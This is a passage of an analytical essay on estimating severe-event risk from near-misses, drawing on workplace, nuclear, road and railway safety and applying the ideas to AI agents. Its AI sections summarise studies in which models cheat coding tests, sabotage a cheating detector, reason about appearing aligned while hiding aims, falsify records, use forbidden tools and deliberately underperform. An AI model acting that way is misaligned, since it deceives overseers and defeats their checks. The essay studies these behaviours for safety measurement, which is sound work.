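All of this depends on estimates of the conditional severities. Safety researchers make these estimates in several ways, which differ in how much judgement they need and how well they have been checked.

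### Injuries that could have killed

The crudest method gives each event a weight of one or zero. An analyst reads the report of a minor injury and counts it only if the same event could realistically have killed someone. A worker may step on a rock in the car park and break a foot, or break it when a forklift drives over it. The two injuries look identical in an American employer's official injury log, but only the second could easily have been fatal.

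*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, describes a study of 1,028 incidents from seven multinational companies in industries such as mining, shipping and grain farming. On average, 21% of reported cases either had caused a death or life-altering injury or could reasonably have done so if repeated. Among the nonserious injuries, the share with that potential ranged from 10% at one company to 36% at another. Two companies with 1,000 nonserious injuries each could therefore have had 100 and 360 with that potential, so injury totals would be a poor way to compare them.

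The researchers left out strains from lifting and similar injuries, which rarely threaten life, so the share among all injuries is probably lower than 21%. They also left out explosions and other accidents that kill several people at once, so the study doesn't show whether the method would have helped at a refinery like Texas City.

The analysts classed 114 of the 126 injuries involving moving vehicles, heights, suspended loads or similar hazards as potentially fatal. They did the same for all 47 injuries involving such things as confined spaces, machine guards or the opening of chemical pipes. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the analysts judged potential from descriptions that included the hazards, and most people would rate a fall from a scaffold as dangerous. A better test would compare the number of high-potential events at each site with the number of deaths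 there in later years.

Judgements of potential also vary from one analyst to another. ASSP's researchers agreed more than 90% of the time once they had written rules to follow. But when safety managers from North American electricity companies classified the same 14 incidents by their own methods, their average agreement was 64%, where 50% would be an even split. Some had pictured the worst possible outcome and others the most likely one, and they disagreed about whether to give credit for safety equipment.

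The electricity companies solved this problem by measuring energy. Research on construction accidents had found that incidents above about 500 joules will most likely cause an injury that needs medical care, and that those above 1,500 joules will most likely kill. The companies set their threshold at 500 foot-pounds, or about 680 joules, roughly the energy of a 150-pound person falling a little over three feet. For everyday use they turned this into simpler rules, such as a fall from four feet, a vehicle crash at 30 miles per hour or contact with 50 volts. After four rounds of testing and revision, agreement was above 95%.

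Their classification also depends on whether a safeguard was in place that works even when people make mistakes. If a worker falls from a transformer 25 feet up and a harness catches her, the event does not count as a potential fatality, but it does if she falls from ten feet up a ladder without a harness and only bruises her leg. For agents, this is the difference between a blocked attempt and a risky action that happened to do no harm.

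A threshold still treats all the events above it alike, so a fall from four feet and a fall from 40 feet each count once. To add up expected harm, as in the agent example, an analyst needs a probability for each event.

### Putting an event into a model of the plant

Nuclear regulators have calculated such probabilities for more than 40 years. The severe event is core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down or melt. Few plants have any record of core damage, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how likely real malfunctions were to lead to it. An expert committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up its precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

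NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators must report certain failures, and contractors screen out about 85% of the reports as unimportant. For the rest, an analyst uses a computer model of that plant. The model contains event trees, which lay out what could happen after a disturbance as each safeguard works or fails, and fault trees, which trace each failure back to its possible causes. The analyst changes the model to match what happened, assigning a probability of one to the disturbance and to the failure of any equipment that broke. Safeguards that worked keep their usual chance of failing, since they might have failed on another day. Adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage gives the conditional core damage probability, which is the conditional severity of the event.

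Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start, and if both fail, the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of disaster is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or four in 100,000. If one generator is out for repair, the probability is 0.02 × 0.1, or two in 1,000, which is 50 times higher. If a generator starts, nobody is hurt in either case, but the second event comes much closer to disaster.

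When equipment is broken but nothing disturbs the plant, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a broken generator raises the rate of core damage from one in 100,000 a year to three in 100,000, and goes unnoticed for three months, the probability rises by a quarter of two in 100,000, or five in a million.

The NRC calls a fault a precursor if its result is at least one in a million. The threshold for a disturbance is often higher, so an ordinary reactor shutdown in which everything works never qualifies. An event with a result of one in 1,000 or more is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. The highest probability I can find for the 1970s on its list of these events is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The fire started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all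 of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems.

The results are as lopsided as those in the agent example. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), US plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

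### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The best-known nuclear precursor happened on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A false signal closed a valve that supplied water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open. Cooling water escaped, but the gauge operators relied on showed the water level rising.

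The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the operators, apparently misled by that reading, had wrongly interfered with the pumps that inject emergency water. They closed a backup valve about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the event did no serious harm.

Eighteen months later, Three Mile Island's second reactor, from the same manufacturer, also lost the water supply to its steam generators. Its relief valve stuck open too, and operators again cut back the emergency water because of a misleading level reading. This time the reactor had been running near full power, and much of the core melted. The introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by Davis-Besse shift supervisor Derivan, describes the two events as almost identical at the start. The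 manufacturer and the NRC had both investigated Davis-Besse, but the President's Commission found that they had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions for such events.

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse is good evidence that severe accidents can have precursors, but weaker evidence that weights would have singled it out. The NRC now gives the event a conditional probability of one in 1,000, which barely makes it a significant precursor, and nobody had calculated that figure before Three Mile Island. Eleven weeks later, a test at the same plant found both emergency feedwater pumps out of order, which scores 30 times higher. In March 1978, an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California scored 0.3. An official working down today's list from the highest score would have reached both of these events before the stuck valve.

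The weights may still be right. An event with a low conditional severity can still lead to disaster, especially if it happens often. But a probability leaves out the useful warning from Davis-Besse, which was how a rising gauge had misled trained operators.

### Why the probabilities are hard to add up

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*, published in 1982, was the first large precursor study. It used the probabilities it assigned to events from 1969 to 1979 to rank those events, and combined them to estimate how often core damage happens. The NRC summarised the estimate as about 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. According to a later NRC report, the study was controversial because the estimate was so high.

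The record since then suggests the critics had a point, at least about using the estimate as a forecast. American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1980. At the estimated rates, they would have had about 7 to 18 severe accidents, but they have had none. Some of the difference must be due to improvements plants made after Three Mile Island. The estimate may have been fair for the 1970s, but it would still have misled a regulator who used it to plan for the 1980s.

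One difficulty is that Rancho Seco, the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island itself dominate the estimate. Including Three Mile Island is legitimate, since an accident that happened has a conditional severity of one. But the estimate is then partly an ordinary count of accidents, with all the uncertainty of a count of one.

Weighting can also count the same risk twice. In a hypothetical plant, core damage requires a power failure while the backup generator is broken. Power fails once in ten years and the generator is broken 1% of the time, so the true rate is one accident in 1,000 years. An analyst who counts power failures and gives each a weight of 0.01 gets the right answer. An analyst who instead counts the days when the generator is broken, and weights each by how much the outage raises that day's risk of core damage, gets almost the same answer. But an analyst who does both and adds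 the results gets about twice the true rate, because the sum includes each possible accident once under power failures and again under generator outages.

NRC analysts now take some precautions against this. If a reactor shuts down while equipment is broken, they calculate both kinds of probability and keep the larger. They also try not to count planned maintenance as an extra risk when the plant model already includes it.

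The NRC still adds up the risk from all precursors in a yearly index to look for trends, and it found no trend from 2015 to 2024. However, an index that gets 65% of its value from two events is not very sensitive. If a decade averages two such events, about one decade in seven will have none by chance, and another one in seven will have four or more. Weighting makes the sum more relevant to severe events but brings back some of the small-numbers problem that lesser events were supposed to solve.

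### From near-collisions to collisions

Road safety researchers often don't need a model of everything that might go wrong, because they can measure how close two vehicles came to colliding. Time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 20 metres behind a lorry and going 10 metres per second faster, the time to collision is two seconds. The driver usually brakes, and the lowest value reached during the encounter shows how close the vehicles came to colliding, with zero meaning a crash.

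Cameras at a junction may record hundreds of encounters below 1.5 seconds and no crashes. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that also estimates the height of once-in-a-century floods, offers a way to extend the pattern to zero. It shows that for many kinds of data, the amounts by which values pass a high threshold follow roughly one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. If the threshold is 1.5 seconds, the probability that an encounter below it becomes a crash is

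P(crash) = (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ, the scale, describes how far a typical encounter goes past the threshold, and ξ, the shape, describes how quickly the most extreme encounters thin out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−1.5/σ).

The estimated crash rate is very sensitive to the shape parameter. With σ at 0.2 seconds, a shape of zero gives one crash in about 1,800 such encounters, a shape of 0.1 gives one in 270, and a shape of −0.1 gives one in about a million. When the shape is estimated from 100 encounters, its standard error is about 0.1, so it would be hard to tell these cases apart.

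Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, checked the method against crash records for right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They measured closeness as the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, which is closely related to time to collision. At seven of 12 sites, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from past crashes. This is a modest success, since junctions have few crashes, which makes the intervals wide. The estimates were also imprecise because the researchers had watched each site only briefly. Their simulations suggested that, if the method's assumptions hold, three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash records.

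The main assumption is that crashes lie at the far end of the same range as near-collisions. A driver who sees a car and brakes late may stop with half a second to spare, and on a worse day might not stop in time. But a driver who is looking at a phone may never brake. If most crashes happen that way, a careful study of late braking will miss them. Critics of the accident triangle similarly object that explosions have different causes from sprained ankles, so studying the minor injuries can miss the causes of the severe ones.

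Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied similar statistics to language models. A single answer either contains instructions for making chlorine gas or it doesn't, so it cannot be a near-miss in the way that a half-second gap can. But the same question can get different answers, and the probability of a harmful one measures, on a continuous scale, how close the question comes to eliciting harm. They estimated this probability for up to 1,000 questions, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extended the line to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions.

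Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Their method still did better than fitting a curve to all the questions, which underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and covered only the case where questions asked after release resemble those in the test.

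### Reaching a rare behaviour in stages

Extrapolation estimates the probability of events beyond the data. Another approach is to collect data on events closer and closer to the rare one. The probability of climbing four flights of stairs is the probability of climbing the first, times the probability of climbing the second after the first, and so on. Each of these probabilities may be easy to measure even if very few people reach the top. Engineers have used this idea since 2001, under the name subset simulation, to estimate the chance that a structure will fail.

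Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to language models with a method they call RareTrap. The behaviour they study most is excessive length, a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a great deal of computing. RareTrap works as follows:

1. It turns random numbers into 1,000 prompts of about 40 tokens each, with the help of a second model's vocabulary, and sends them to the model under test.
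2. It finds the length that the longest 10% of replies reach, and keeps the 100 prompts that produced them.
3. It makes small random changes to those prompts. If a changed prompt still gets a reply past the threshold, it joins the new set of 1,000, and if not, the previous version stays in.
4. It repeats the last two steps with a higher threshold each time, until at least 10% of the set reaches 20,000 tokens.

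Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1, and the last factor is the share of the final set that reaches the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one reply that long, too few for a useful estimate.

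Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for excessively long output and extreme repetition, and two commercial models for length alone. On prompts from the same source, the rate of excessively long output ranged from about one prompt in 3,000 for Claude to every prompt tried for Phi-4-reasoning. The rate for GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, was about one in 76, and in nearly all of those cases the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and gave no visible answer. Claude's low rate is partly due to a safety filter that blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the comparison reflects differences between products as well as models.

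The researchers compared RareTrap with ordinary random sampling in four cases common enough to count directly. In all four, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct counting. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events, which matter most here.

The estimates also depend heavily on the source of the prompts. Replacing the second model, whose vocabulary shapes the prompts, sometimes changed an estimate more than fiftyfold. Rankings were more stable, at least in the one small comparison the results allow. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning repeated itself more often than Qwen3.8-27B with prompts from either of two sources, but the gap was about 15% with one and sevenfold with the other. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates that users would see.

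The method needs a severity score with many possible values. Length works because a 900-token reply is closer to the target than a 300-token one, so the software can rank the prompts and keep the worst 10%. If the score were yes or no, and none of the first 1,000 replies were a yes, every prompt would tie and the software could not select a worst 10%. Even with length, ties can bias the estimates, and the current version does not correct for them.

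Yes-or-no outcomes require a different approach. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, whereas RareTrap needs only its replies.

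### A severity scale for agents

None of these experiments measured destructive actions by agents, and a good score for such actions may be harder to find than one for long replies. A developer could score a session by how far the agent got toward deleting production data. The agent might look for the database password, connect, write a delete command and run it. The score would rise at each of these steps, and RareTrap could start from sessions in which the agent only looked for the password.

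Weighting lesser events by how close they came would work for an agent that goes wrong gradually. It would work less well for one that means to clear a scratch folder and gets the path wrong, because that agent goes from a score of zero to a disaster in one command. Its earlier sessions may all look equally far from the mistake. Scoring closeness by the number of records a command would delete has the same problem, since a command usually deletes either none or all of them.

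Until developers have such a score, they can sort denied actions into types and estimate a weight for each. In the example of the 905 denials, the obvious uncertainty is in the number of deletions. With only five, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 per million sessions, so the expected number of severe events could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.58 even if the weight of 0.05 were exactly right.

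The weight on the 900 scratch-folder writes could matter just as much. It would be hard to confirm that this weight is as low as one in a million, since by the rule of three that would take three million trials without a severe outcome. But the developer only needs to show that the writes contribute less harm than the deletions. They would contribute as much only if their conditional severity were about one in 3,600, and around 10,800 trials without a severe outcome would be enough to rule that out.

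## Whether lesser and severe events share causes

Weighting lesser events by how close they came to disaster helps only if severe events develop from the kinds of lesser events on the list. Heinrich's followers think minor and severe events share causes, but Manuele and other critics think they usually don't. Both sides have argued mostly from injury statistics, but Wright (2002) argued in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* that such statistics cannot settle the question.

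Wright objects that people confuse a constant ratio with a common cause. At a level crossing, a collision may happen because a driver tries to beat the train. Whether anyone dies depends on other things, such as the train's speed and the number of passengers. A crossing on a fast line could therefore have far more deaths per collision than one on a slow line, even if drivers try to beat the train for the same reasons at both.

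Wright found this mistake in several studies that claimed to refute the common-cause hypothesis. Saloniemi and Oksanen, for instance, reported in 1998 that the death rate in Finnish construction rose when building declined, and took this as a sign that deaths had different causes from less serious accidents. Their data covered accidents, working hours and the volume of construction, but not the causes of the accidents. Supporters of the hypothesis made a similar mistake. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery compared 408 major injuries with 6,435 minor ones at a Shell site in Texas and found that the victims had been doing much the same things. In both groups, just under 30% had been assembling or dismantling equipment. Wright points out that what the victims were doing doesn't explain why they got hurt.

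### Causes on a British railway

For her own test, Wright collected 240 events at one British train company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had damaged property, and 198 were near-misses. The company had held formal inquiries into the fatal and injury events. More than half of the near-misses came from confidential reports by drivers, and most of the others came from brief investigations of trains that had passed a stop signal.

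She read each report, drew a tree of the event's causes, and assigned a code for each factor that the text clearly showed had contributed. The 21 possible codes covered technical faults, errors and violations by front-line staff, training and maintenance, and decisions made higher in the organization, such as those about procedures and staffing. She assigned 750 codes across the 240 events. When two trained coders worked separately on 14 of the events, they agreed on 78% of the codes.

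Fatal and injury events averaged 4.6 codes each and near-misses 2.9, but that may only mean that the company investigated the serious events more thoroughly. Wright therefore compared each code's share of all the codes at each level of severity. The shares differed significantly for only three of the 21 codes.

| Cause | Share of codes, fatal and injury events | Share of codes, near-misses | Ratio |
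|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based errors | 10.2% | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% | 11 |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% | 2.4 |

A knowledge-based error is a mistake in a situation for which the person has no ready-made rule. Wright concluded that the results gave "qualified support" to the common-cause hypothesis. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also describes a comparison at one British company. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf studied trains that had passed stop signals in the Netherlands, and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near-misses (*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, 2007).

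The British sample could reveal only large differences, because the 17 fatal and injury events had just 78 codes between them. A cause that made up 10% of the near-miss codes would have needed to make up roughly 20% or more of those 78 for the difference to be detected. Rule violations, the code that most resembles an agent breaking a code freeze, were also more common in fatal and injury events than in less severe ones. This would have counted as a fourth difference if Wright had not used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

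However, the three differences Wright found may not be real. Managers investigated the serious events, and she suspects that they tend to look for faults in training and procedures. A driver who reports his own near-miss may never realise that he misunderstood the situation.

There is also a problem with the test itself. Causes can be shared without being shared in equal proportions, and Wright tested for equal proportions. As in the identity for the severe rate, write r for the rate of lesser events, here those from a given cause, and s for their conditional severity. If R is the rate of lesser events from all causes, and S the rate of severe events that grow out of them, then

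share of lesser events = r / R

share of severe events = rs / S

The two shares match for every cause only if s is the same for every cause. In that case, removing any one cause would reduce lesser and severe events by the same percentage. Ratios can therefore be evidence about causes, contrary to Wright's claim that they have no bearing on them, although she is correct that a ratio can differ between two crossings with the same causes. If minor accidents fall much faster than deaths at the same sites, and neither the reporting nor the hazards have changed, the causes probably contribute different shares of minor accidents and deaths.

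One of the arguments Wright rejects is stronger than she acknowledges. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book cites American figures showing that the frequency of injuries fell by 80% over 40 years, while deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Wright takes this as a sign that the two are related, and they may well be. But the remaining injuries were about 65% more likely to be fatal or totally disabling, which is hard to reconcile with equal proportions unless reporting or the mix of work had changed.

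Near-misses may still help identify the causes of an AI agent's severe actions, even if those causes are much less common among near-misses. For example, if the training problems behind railway deaths also occur in near-misses, a company can find them by examining the codes for near-misses, even if they make up fewer than 1% of those codes, but not by tracking only the total number of near-misses.

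### Fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finland and the Netherlands

The best-known study to find different causes is also Finnish. In 1992 Salminen and colleagues compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones in southern Finland. According to Wright, they sorted the contributing factors into 14 categories and found about 12 factors per accident. The distribution of factors differed significantly between fatal and non-fatal accidents, so they rejected the common-cause hypothesis. Work habits fell from 17% of the factors in non-fatal accidents to 11% in fatal ones, while organisational factors rose from 7% to 11%, which fits Manuele's view that management decisions matter more in severe accidents.

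Wright objects that the study did not test which individual factors differed, and that the "serious" group included some events that could have been serious but were not. The study's two groups also overlapped by about 85%, if we add up the smaller of the two percentages for each factor. On the British railway, the same calculation for fatal and injury events and near-misses can give no more than about 75%, because the three causes in the table account for 34.5% of the codes in one group and 9.9% in the other. The study that rejected the hypothesis found more overlap than the one that supported it. The comparison is rough, because Salminen and colleagues did not look at near-misses and small samples exaggerate differences. But it suggests that the two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much overlap should count as a common cause.

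Dutch researchers have avoided some of this difficulty by separating accidents by hazard. They maintain a database of accidents investigated by labour inspectors, which represents each accident as a path through a series of failed safety barriers. By 2018 it held more than 30,000 occupational accidents. *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) covers 12 years of these cases. The researchers found that the ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents depends on the hazard. Bellamy concluded in 2015 that studying ordinary workplace accidents can help prevent major ones, provided the accidents being compared involve the same type of hazard.

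An invented example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 slips on level floors, one of them fatal, and 100 falls from ladders, five of them fatal. Ladders account for 9% of the accidents but 83% of the deaths, so a researcher who pools all the accidents will find that deaths and injuries have different causes. But if unsecured ladders cause about half of both the fatal and the nonfatal ladder falls, a researcher who looks only at ladder falls will find a common cause. In the American figures in the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries.

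Some of the variation between hazards may come from reporting. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2012), assumes that employers report every fatal accident but not every reportable injury. If a hazard causes ten deaths and 190 serious injuries, its true fatal share is 5%, but it appears to be 9.5% when employers report only half of the injuries. Hazards whose injuries are reported less often would therefore seem more lethal compared with others than they are.

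Restricting the comparison by hazard also explains why some near-misses resemble accidents more than others do. In 1998 Kaplan, Battles and Mercer compared the causes of blood transfusion errors in 371 reports. Near-misses that could have caused serious or minor harm had much the same mix of technical, human and organisational causes as events that did cause such harm. Near-misses that could not have harmed anyone had a different mix of causes from actual events that harmed nobody. Wright considers the study inconclusive, partly because it used broad categories and a very strict threshold for calling a difference significant.

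The corresponding hazard for an agent is probably the kind of damage it could do, so researchers should compare deletions with deletions and break-ins with break-ins.

### Cheating that led to worse behaviour

AI researchers can create a suspected cause and observe its effects, whereas railway researchers have to infer causes from reports. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on coding tasks from Claude's training that they knew could be cheated.

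When the model learned to cheat, its behaviour became sharply worse on tests of more serious misconduct. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and the detector it produced was 65% as effective as a baseline model's. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned with its developers while hiding other aims. The training had rewarded cheating on coding tasks, but never sabotage or deceit about the model's goals.

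This is the best evidence that minor and serious violations by a model can come from one disposition, and it supports Heinrich's view that lesser and severe events share causes. A refinery is a poor comparison on this point because its ladders and gauges are separate and can fail for different reasons.

However, another version of the experiment shows that the amount of cheating does not determine how bad the other behaviour gets. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct on the other tests was 75–90% lower. A developer who counted only cheating would have rated the two versions as equally dangerous. The model seems to have learned something broader from cheating when it understood cheating to be forbidden. If so, the reason for a violation predicts severe behaviour, and logs of violations usually leave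 that reason out.

The setup was also artificial, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked. The experiment therefore shows that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in agent tasks, so lesser events in chat would have been a poor guide to how it behaved as an agent.

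### Three violations under the same conditions

If different violations share a cause, conditions that make one more frequent should usually make the others more frequent too. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, using about 39,000 runs with seven open-weight models. They studied three violations: putting false information in a record, using a risky tool despite a warning, and deliberately answering questions badly.

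Giving models a reason for the violation made it more common in both tasks where researchers tried this. In one record-keeping scenario, the model had to report an album's sales. The original rule required actual sales, but a replacement publicity rule specified a larger figure from the distribution ledger. Across all the record-keeping scenarios, replacement rules like this raised the average rate of false records from 1.2% to 24.8%. In the question-answering task, the researchers told models to give a wrong answer if a correct one could help someone do harm. Accuracy fell by 20 to 39 percentage points on hazardous questions and by less than four on harmless ones.

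These results are suggestive, but the two reasons were different, and both came from the prompt. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may just have been following instructions that came with a justification. The common cause could then be obedience, which would not predict what an agent does when nobody has invited it to break a rule.

Models used the risky tool more often when they had no other way to finish the task. When the normal tool failed permanently instead of briefly, use of the risky one rose in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario and fell in none. An impossible task also seems to have contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But the researchers did not close off the legitimate route in the other two tasks, so their results don't show whether doing so would also have led to more false records. Raising the stakes had no consistent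 effect. For example, adding a sentence that linked the outcome to the interests of the model or its client lowered the average rate of false records from 36.7% to 32.5%.

Only one condition, a notice that the model was being evaluated, appeared in all three tasks. It lowered the rate of false records from 32.4% to 25.4% and tended to reduce use of the risky tool when the normal one had permanently failed. But it increased deliberate underperformance in six of the seven models, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. All these effects were weak or unstable. They might reflect a single tendency to look cautious, which breaks the rules only in the task where the model is supposed to answer every question as well as it can.

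A common disposition should also make models that are prone to one violation prone to the others. Qi and colleagues did not test this, but their figures allow a limited comparison. In the cybersecurity scenario, when the normal tool was only briefly unavailable, GLM-5.3 used the risky tool in 73 of 102 runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash never used it. But GLM-5.3 falsified 14% of its records and DeepSeek V4 Flash falsified 28%, so ranking these two models by one violation would have put them in the wrong order for the other. Two models are far too few to show that the violations are unrelated, and the description of the risky tool in this scenario mentioned an authorised change request, which may have made the tool seem legitimate.

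Even the same violation had different causes in different models. When the normal tool failed permanently, DeepSeek V4 Flash used the risky one in 42 of 102 runs, always after the normal tool had returned an error. GLM-5.3 used the risky tool in 84 runs, and in 80 of them it had never tried the normal one. Repairing the normal tool would remove the trigger for DeepSeek V4 Flash's violations but would do little about GLM-5.3's. A monitor that recorded only the use of a prohibited tool would not show this difference.

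None of these violations was severe. The risky tool did nothing except record that the model had called it. The study can therefore help show whether different kinds of lesser events share causes, but it doesn't show whether any of them share causes with severe actions.

### Severe failures with no lesser form

The common-cause hypothesis fails completely for severe actions that never appear in a milder form. For example, an agent might send a company's customer list to a stranger without ever having tried to send anything to an outsider before. Weighting cannot help with such events, which make up the term u in the identity for the severe rate.

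A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 uses the number of types seen exactly once to estimate how often new types will turn up, without knowing what they will be. If 1,000 sessions each show at most one type of failure, and 20 types have appeared only once, the chance that the next session will show a new type is about 20 in 1,000. But a confidence bound built on this estimate normally holds only if the number of sessions was fixed in advance. A developer who checks after every session and stops when the result looks good can get a bound that is too optimistic.

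*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an imaginary gambler. She starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below 10%. In a simple version, her money grows by 10% after a session with no new type and shrinks by 90% after a session with one. If the true chance is 10% or more, the game is not in her favour, so the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. Once she reaches $20, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

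If no new type appears, this takes 32 sessions, close to the number the rule of three gives. Each new type cancels the winnings from about 24 sessions. New types are common early in testing, so a gambler who starts at once may lose nearly everything. The full method therefore averages over many gamblers who start at different times and bet different amounts.

Li and colleagues tested a method for showing that the next session is unlikely to contain a new type of failure. They used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types with the help of a language model. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10%, partly because the true chance started at about 15% and fell slowly. A variant checks only some of the sessions against reference labels, which in this experiment came from a language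 model, and uses a less reliable labeller for the rest. It needed 896 reference labels instead of 3,045, but it also needed more sessions, 8,943 in all.

The method does not account for severity. It counts a new way of misnaming a file the same as the first theft of a password. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an unseen failure could be improbable and still do enormous damage. The bound does limit u, because a severe failure with no lesser form would be a new type, but a limit of 10% per session is of little use for events that may happen once in a million sessions.

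If a developer counts only severe failures and none has occurred yet, any severe failure would be a new type, and the bound would be about as weak as the rule of three. The result also depends on how broadly the developer defines a type. If all wrong-path deletions are one type, an agent that has cleared the wrong scratch folder could later delete a production database, and that would not count as a new type of failure.

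### An experiment on shared causes in agents

A direct test would change how often an agent commits a lesser violation and measure whether the rate of its severe actions also changes. Researchers could post-train three versions of one model. One would be trained to stop retrying blocked commands, another to stop using credentials it wasn't given, and the third, as a control, would get the same amount of unrelated training. Researchers would then run all three on the same sandboxed tasks, where the models could delete production data or break into another company's systems.

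Several features of the design by Qi and colleagues would be useful in a test of severe actions. They ran the same models on every task, compared conditions that differed in only one respect, included one condition in all the tasks, and checked that the models could do the work properly without pressure to break the rules. The test would also have to check that each version of the model could still carry out the severe actions. Otherwise a drop in break-ins might only mean that the training had made the model worse at hacking.

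If training against retries reduced both deletions and break-ins, even in tasks unlike those used in training, that would be strong evidence of a general disposition to overreach. If it reduced only deletions, that would suggest that lesser and severe events share causes only within one kind of hazard, as in the Dutch accident research. If it reduced neither, developers would have little reason to treat retries as a sign of danger. The researchers should also compare two versions that retry equally often, one of which learned in training that retrying was allowed. If one version took more severe actions than the other, that would show that counting retries is not enough to predict severe actions, even when the two kinds of event share a cause.

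The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If 1% of runs end in a severe action and the training halves that rate, the researchers would need about 4,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the initial rate is one in 100,000, they would need about 4.7 million. They would probably have to use tasks that tempt an agent much more than ordinary work does, then weaken the temptation in steps to see whether the effect persists.

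## Whether more lesser events go with more severe ones

A count of lesser events can be useful even if nobody knows what causes them. If mines with many near-misses also tend to have more deaths, an inspector can visit those mines first. Researchers have looked for this association in several industries, and their results seem to conflict. Mines with more near-misses have more deaths, but construction companies with more injuries apparently don't, and US airlines with more accidents have had, if anything, fewer deaths.

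### Near-misses and deaths in American mines

American mines must report deaths and injuries to the federal mine safety agency, along with certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment. Yorio and Moore used these reports to follow 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted the lesser events at each mine in one year and tested how well the counts predicted whether anyone would die there the next year. Deaths occurred in 668 mine-years (a mine-year is one mine active for one year), or about one in 300.

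*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar analysis of 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 mine-years that had at least one death. Both studies report odds ratios, where 1.10 means that each additional event in one year goes with 10% higher odds of a death in the next.

| Each additional event in the previous year | 2000–2012, no controls | 2000–2012, controlling for hours worked and the other events | 2006–2017, controlling for hours worked |
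|---|---|---|---|
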